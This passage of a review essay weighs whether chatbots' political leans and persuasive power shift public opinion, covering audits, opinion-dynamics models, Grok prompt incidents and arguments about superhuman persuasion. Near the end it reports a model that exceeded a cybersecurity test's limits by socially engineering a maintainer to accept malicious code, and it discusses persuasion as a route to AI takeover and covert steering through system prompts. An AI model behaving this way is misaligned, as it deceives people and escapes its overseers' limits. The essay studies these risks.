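These figures cover searches on every subject. The closest figure for politics is from the Change Research poll, in which 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. Nobody has established how many of those searches produce an AI summary. If a third of these voters saw one, summaries would reach more voters than chatbots would.

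A summary also avoids the problem with the hidden instruction, because the user has already asked the political question. Xu and colleagues found that one-sided summaries shifted attitudes on health topics by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they chose the slant themselves and measured its effect immediately. The effect of ordinary political summaries would depend on how slanted they are.

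## Whether a lean and the power to persuade add up to steering by the model

The audits and persuasion experiments provide good evidence that chatbots lean left and can change people's minds. But these findings alone don't show that chatbots are moving society to the left, even though a great many people use them. Aldahoul and colleagues criticise earlier audits for overlooking this, and point out that a model's expressed views and its influence on users "need not move together".

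### The missing premises

A default lean changes public opinion only if four other things are also true.

| Premise | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| The model voices its lean in ordinary use | Its answers to open questions regularly favour one side in what they include or stress | The lean appears only when a test forces a choice |
| The lean reaches people it could move | Many users ask about topics on which the model leans, and some of them don't already agree with it | Users rarely raise these topics, or those who do already share the model's view |
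| The slant moves people toward the lean | Users end up closer to the model's side than a balanced source would have left them | Users discount the slant, react against it, or move only because of facts that any source would have given them |
| The shift lasts or accumulates | Opinion is still different months later, or each conversation adds to the last | The shift fades before the next conversation, or repeated arguments stop working |

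The lean has a lasting effect on opinion only if all four of these are true. If they are weakly true, the effect may be small but real.

The premises can hold for one topic and fail for another. For example, the effect of a slanted answer about an obscure ballot measure only has to last until the vote, which may be the next day.

### A lean that the main assistants share

A chatbot's default political lean could matter more than instructed persuasion, even if it has a much smaller effect on each person, because it may face less opposition. Rival campaigns that both use persuasive chatbots partly cancel each other out, but if the main assistants all lean the same way, they push all their users in one direction.

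In a hypothetical state with a million voters, each of two parties runs a persuasive chatbot that reaches 100,000 people. One chatbot persuades 6% of them to switch to its party and the other persuades 5%, so the parties gain 6,000 and 5,000 votes, a net difference of 1,000. Meanwhile, 400,000 voters ask ordinary assistants about the election, and the assistants' shared lean persuades 0.5% of them, or 2,000 people. The lean has about a tenth of the campaigns' effect on each person but twice their net effect. None of the experiments on default lean was large enough to reliably detect an effect of half a percentage point.

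The result depends on the assistants all leaning the same way. If the assistants used by 60% of those people leaned one way and the rest leaned equally far the other way, the net gain would fall from 2,000 votes to 400.

The evidence that assistants share a lean is mixed. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, but the edits shifted the opinions in the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The biases were largely similar across the families, perhaps because developers train on much the same internet text.

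The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with these biases (0.41). The models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked directly, but made other people's posts about it less favourable. An audit of stated opinions could therefore get the direction of a model's influence wrong.

Consumer products may differ more than the models in that experiment. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and other assistants handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others.

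The assistants might also share a direction that is neither left nor right. The writer Dan Williams calls language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back toward expert opinion, after social media moved it toward the general public. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes this view and welcomes the change. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes an article that found some support for it in data from the Cooperative Election Study. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* is also hopeful and suggests that a handful of AIs are rebuilding a shared reality.

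Other people worry about this same mechanism, in which a few systems give similar answers to a very large number of users. It is more reassuring on questions of fact, where experts are usually a better guide than a random post. Expertise cannot settle how much inequality a country should accept, so moving many users toward the same view on that question is harder to defend.

### How a small bias could grow

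A bias might also spread from one person to another. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see other people express. The original opinion has weight λ, which is higher for more stubborn people, and the opinions of others have weight 1 − λ.

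An AI system edits the posts, so that readers see a slightly altered version of each opinion x:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the position the AI pulls toward, and a lower m means a stronger pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind and influences everyone. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

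(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose one round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and m is 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, and average opinion eventually moves 3.8 points. With λ at 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, and it moves only 1.25 points. The network can amplify a bias or dampen it, depending on how stubborn people are.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let an AI edit their posts, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody in the simulations notices or discounts the editing, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say only a large study of real users could confirm the effect. The model also describes edited posts, which readers take for another person's opinion. A slant in a private chat would spread this way only if the user repeated it to others.

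Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, cites work from the 1950s by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, which found that media influence most people indirectly. "Opinion leaders" follow the news and discuss it with their friends and families, and people give more weight to the views of those close to them than to any broadcast. Badouard sees this as a reason to doubt that media have strong effects. But a chatbot could also influence people who never use one in this way, if opinion leaders consult it.

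### Why the push may be weak

The simplest reply to the shared-direction argument is that the effect on each person may be zero, in which case the total effect is zero even across a billion users. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from unsteered models, and the effects other teams found are small. Decades of research on news and campaigns also make a small effect more likely. Aldahoul and colleagues summarise this research as showing that most sources persuade very little, that their effects fade quickly, and that they mainly affect people who know little about politics.

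A slant that follows the user would also weaken a chatbot's overall effect on opinion, because it would move supporters of the two parties in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots opinionated statements and found that all tended to agree, some more than others. The Algorithms+Elections Project found a slight tilt toward the user in ChatGPT's answers.

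Other sources compete with chatbots too. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that political messages must compete for scarce attention, and that people will find reasons to dismiss a chatbot they disagree with, as they already do with newspapers and politicians. He worries more that governments and news media will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

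Competition is weaker in some places than others. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X whose accuracy users had asked Grok about. About 84% had no Community Note, a correction written by other users, and only 968 displayed one. Those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok, which usually replied within about a minute. The sample overstates Grok's dominance because it contains only posts that someone had asked Grok about. But readers of these posts often saw Grok's verdict before any correction from other users, and usually saw no such correction at all.

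### Who chose the side

In an experiment, researchers write the prompt, so they know whether anyone chose which side the model takes. This is harder to tell in a commercial product, because a company can also choose a side during training.

Suppose a company spent months rewarding a model for replies that favoured lower taxes, then released it without a system prompt. Auditors would find a conservative lean on taxes but have no way to tell whether the company had trained it in or the training text had produced it by accident. In this sense, post-training is a kind of instruction, and researchers can mistake its results for a default that nobody chose.

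A public example comes from Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Musk invited X users to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but factually true. He asked for a type of material without naming a position on any policy. If training on the replies changed Grok's political answers, the change would appear in an audit as part of Grok's default lean, even though it began with Musk's decision.

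The system prompt is a quicker way to steer a model. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is right, a person chose both the topic and the answer, so this was a case of instruction.

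Velez and colleagues argue that operators who secretly instruct a model to persuade face a trade-off, because discreet persuasion has little effect, as their eight-week experiment suggests, and users notice when the model pushes harder. Pushing harder may also make the product worse. When the team scored replies with a model that predicts what users prefer, the discreet ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

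Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert steering by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for more politicised answers. This should work well for a sudden change like the one in May 2025, but less well for a slant that a company trained into a model before release, because auditors would have no earlier answers from that model for comparison. Velez and colleagues changed only their assistant's system prompt, and say that post-training could make a model more persuasive than their assistant was.

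Responsibility is harder to assign for "Explain this post", a button on X that asks Grok for background on another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it with the prompt X had published for the feature. They ran the prompt five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, producing 1,170 claims by Grok, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the stance of each claim.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The team estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (interval 9 to 38).

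The prompt contained four guidelines, and the team removed them one at a time. One told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid to offend). The bias was 20 points larger (interval 11 to 28) with all four guidelines than with this one removed, and without it the bias was not statistically significant. The posts were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between pro-life and pro-choice posts can't explain the increase.

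The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, and nobody measured whether Grok's explanations changed readers' minds. It is good evidence that a single line in a prompt can slant a widely available feature, but it doesn't show that the feature has changed opinion on abortion.

X and the model both contributed to this slant. X told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, and Grok's training led it to treat the pro-choice view as mainstream, or at least to answer as if it did. The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have had abortion in mind. But X could remove most of the slant by deleting that line, so the company controls the slant even if it didn't intend it.

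One way to decide who is steering is to ask whose choice would have to change for the slant to disappear. In May 2025, by xAI's account, it was the choice of whoever altered the prompt. For "Explain this post", it is X's choice of guideline. The other experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues comes closest to steering by the model, because the models shifted the opinions in the posts they edited despite an instruction to preserve them. But developers had chosen the training methods, and a company also makes a choice when it keeps a lean it knows about and can reduce.

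Aldahoul and colleagues end their abstract by warning about models that companies or governments control. Their results support that concern better than one about an unprompted lean, because the shift they found came from the steered conversations.

### Systems with aims of their own

Today's default leans look like habits of emphasis. Some researchers worry about future systems that would persuade people in pursuit of the system's own goals. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, makes the case in five steps:

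1. AI systems are already within the human range at persuasion and manipulation.
2. They could go well beyond the best humans, and may do so soon.
3. That ability would be central to many of the likeliest early routes to an AI takeover.
4. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs or entrench preferences that people would have rejected on reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to prevent or counteract it.

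Linch uses "superhuman" to mean something like a system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, and does not assume that such a system could hypnotise people or find arguments nobody can resist.

Linch's definition of persuasion includes both deliberate lying and what the article calls "metastrategic" persuasion, in which training gives a model a disposition that influences people without the model planning to. The article's examples of the second kind are flattery and a biased model's selective presentation of facts, and default lean belongs with them. Counting both kinds makes sense for someone concerned with AI's total influence, but evidence about one kind supports few conclusions about the other.

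A lean only affects the answers to questions that users happen to ask, whereas a system with an aim could raise a topic itself, look for the people most open to its message and try another approach if the first one failed. Failing to detect an effect from unsteered chatbots is therefore weak evidence against Linch's concern. Experiments on instructed persuasion are more relevant, because they indicate what a system with an aim could achieve. But neither kind of study shows whether a later system would have aims or what they would be. For example, a model's support for a higher minimum wage on a survey is not evidence that it would try to win elections for the left.

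There is strong evidence that models can persuade people, at least in short conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 study in which leading models competed with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 text conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did.

A model has also used persuasion without being told to. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's review of its own research, describes a model that went beyond what the test allowed while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering, meaning deception aimed at people instead of computers, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model chose persuasion as a means, but people had set the task,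 which had nothing to do with politics. The incident shows that a capable system may try to manipulate someone when that helps with its task, but not that the system had a lasting aim of its own.

Tadepalli doubts that the laboratory results hold outside the lab. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if they were as persuasive as the studies suggest, there should be signs of it, and Tadepalli finds none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, largely agrees about today's systems and places them somewhere between the average person and the average professional at real-world persuasion, partly because industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted AI unusually fast.

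Tadepalli treats the gap as a warning against assuming that progress on easily tested tasks will extend to messier ones, while Linch expects the systems to keep improving. But because of recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder. He expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

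Simon and Linch disagree largely about whether attention is a fixed limit or something a more capable system could learn to win. Simon defines persuasion narrowly, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch's definition includes capturing attention, building relationships and changing what people think others believe. A system that was good at all of these could overcome the limit on attention that Simon's argument depends on. Nobody has tested this, since most experiments measure one short conversation that researchers arranged.

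Other sceptics question the very idea of a superintelligent system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the idea to myths at least twenty years older than today's language models, which it describes as very good statistical models of human language. If this view is right, AI's future influence will depend on the models' tendencies and on the people who run them.

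Persuasive AI could still do lasting harm even if no AI system ever chose a side for itself. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that people often want to lock in their own ideology and impose it on others. Ideologies now lose followers and change from one generation to the next, but highly persuasive AI could remove many of the obstacles to preserving them. People might then let their children see only content that matched their beliefs, for fear that someone else's AI would manipulate them. In the extreme, this could produce isolated ideological groups or a stable authoritarian state.
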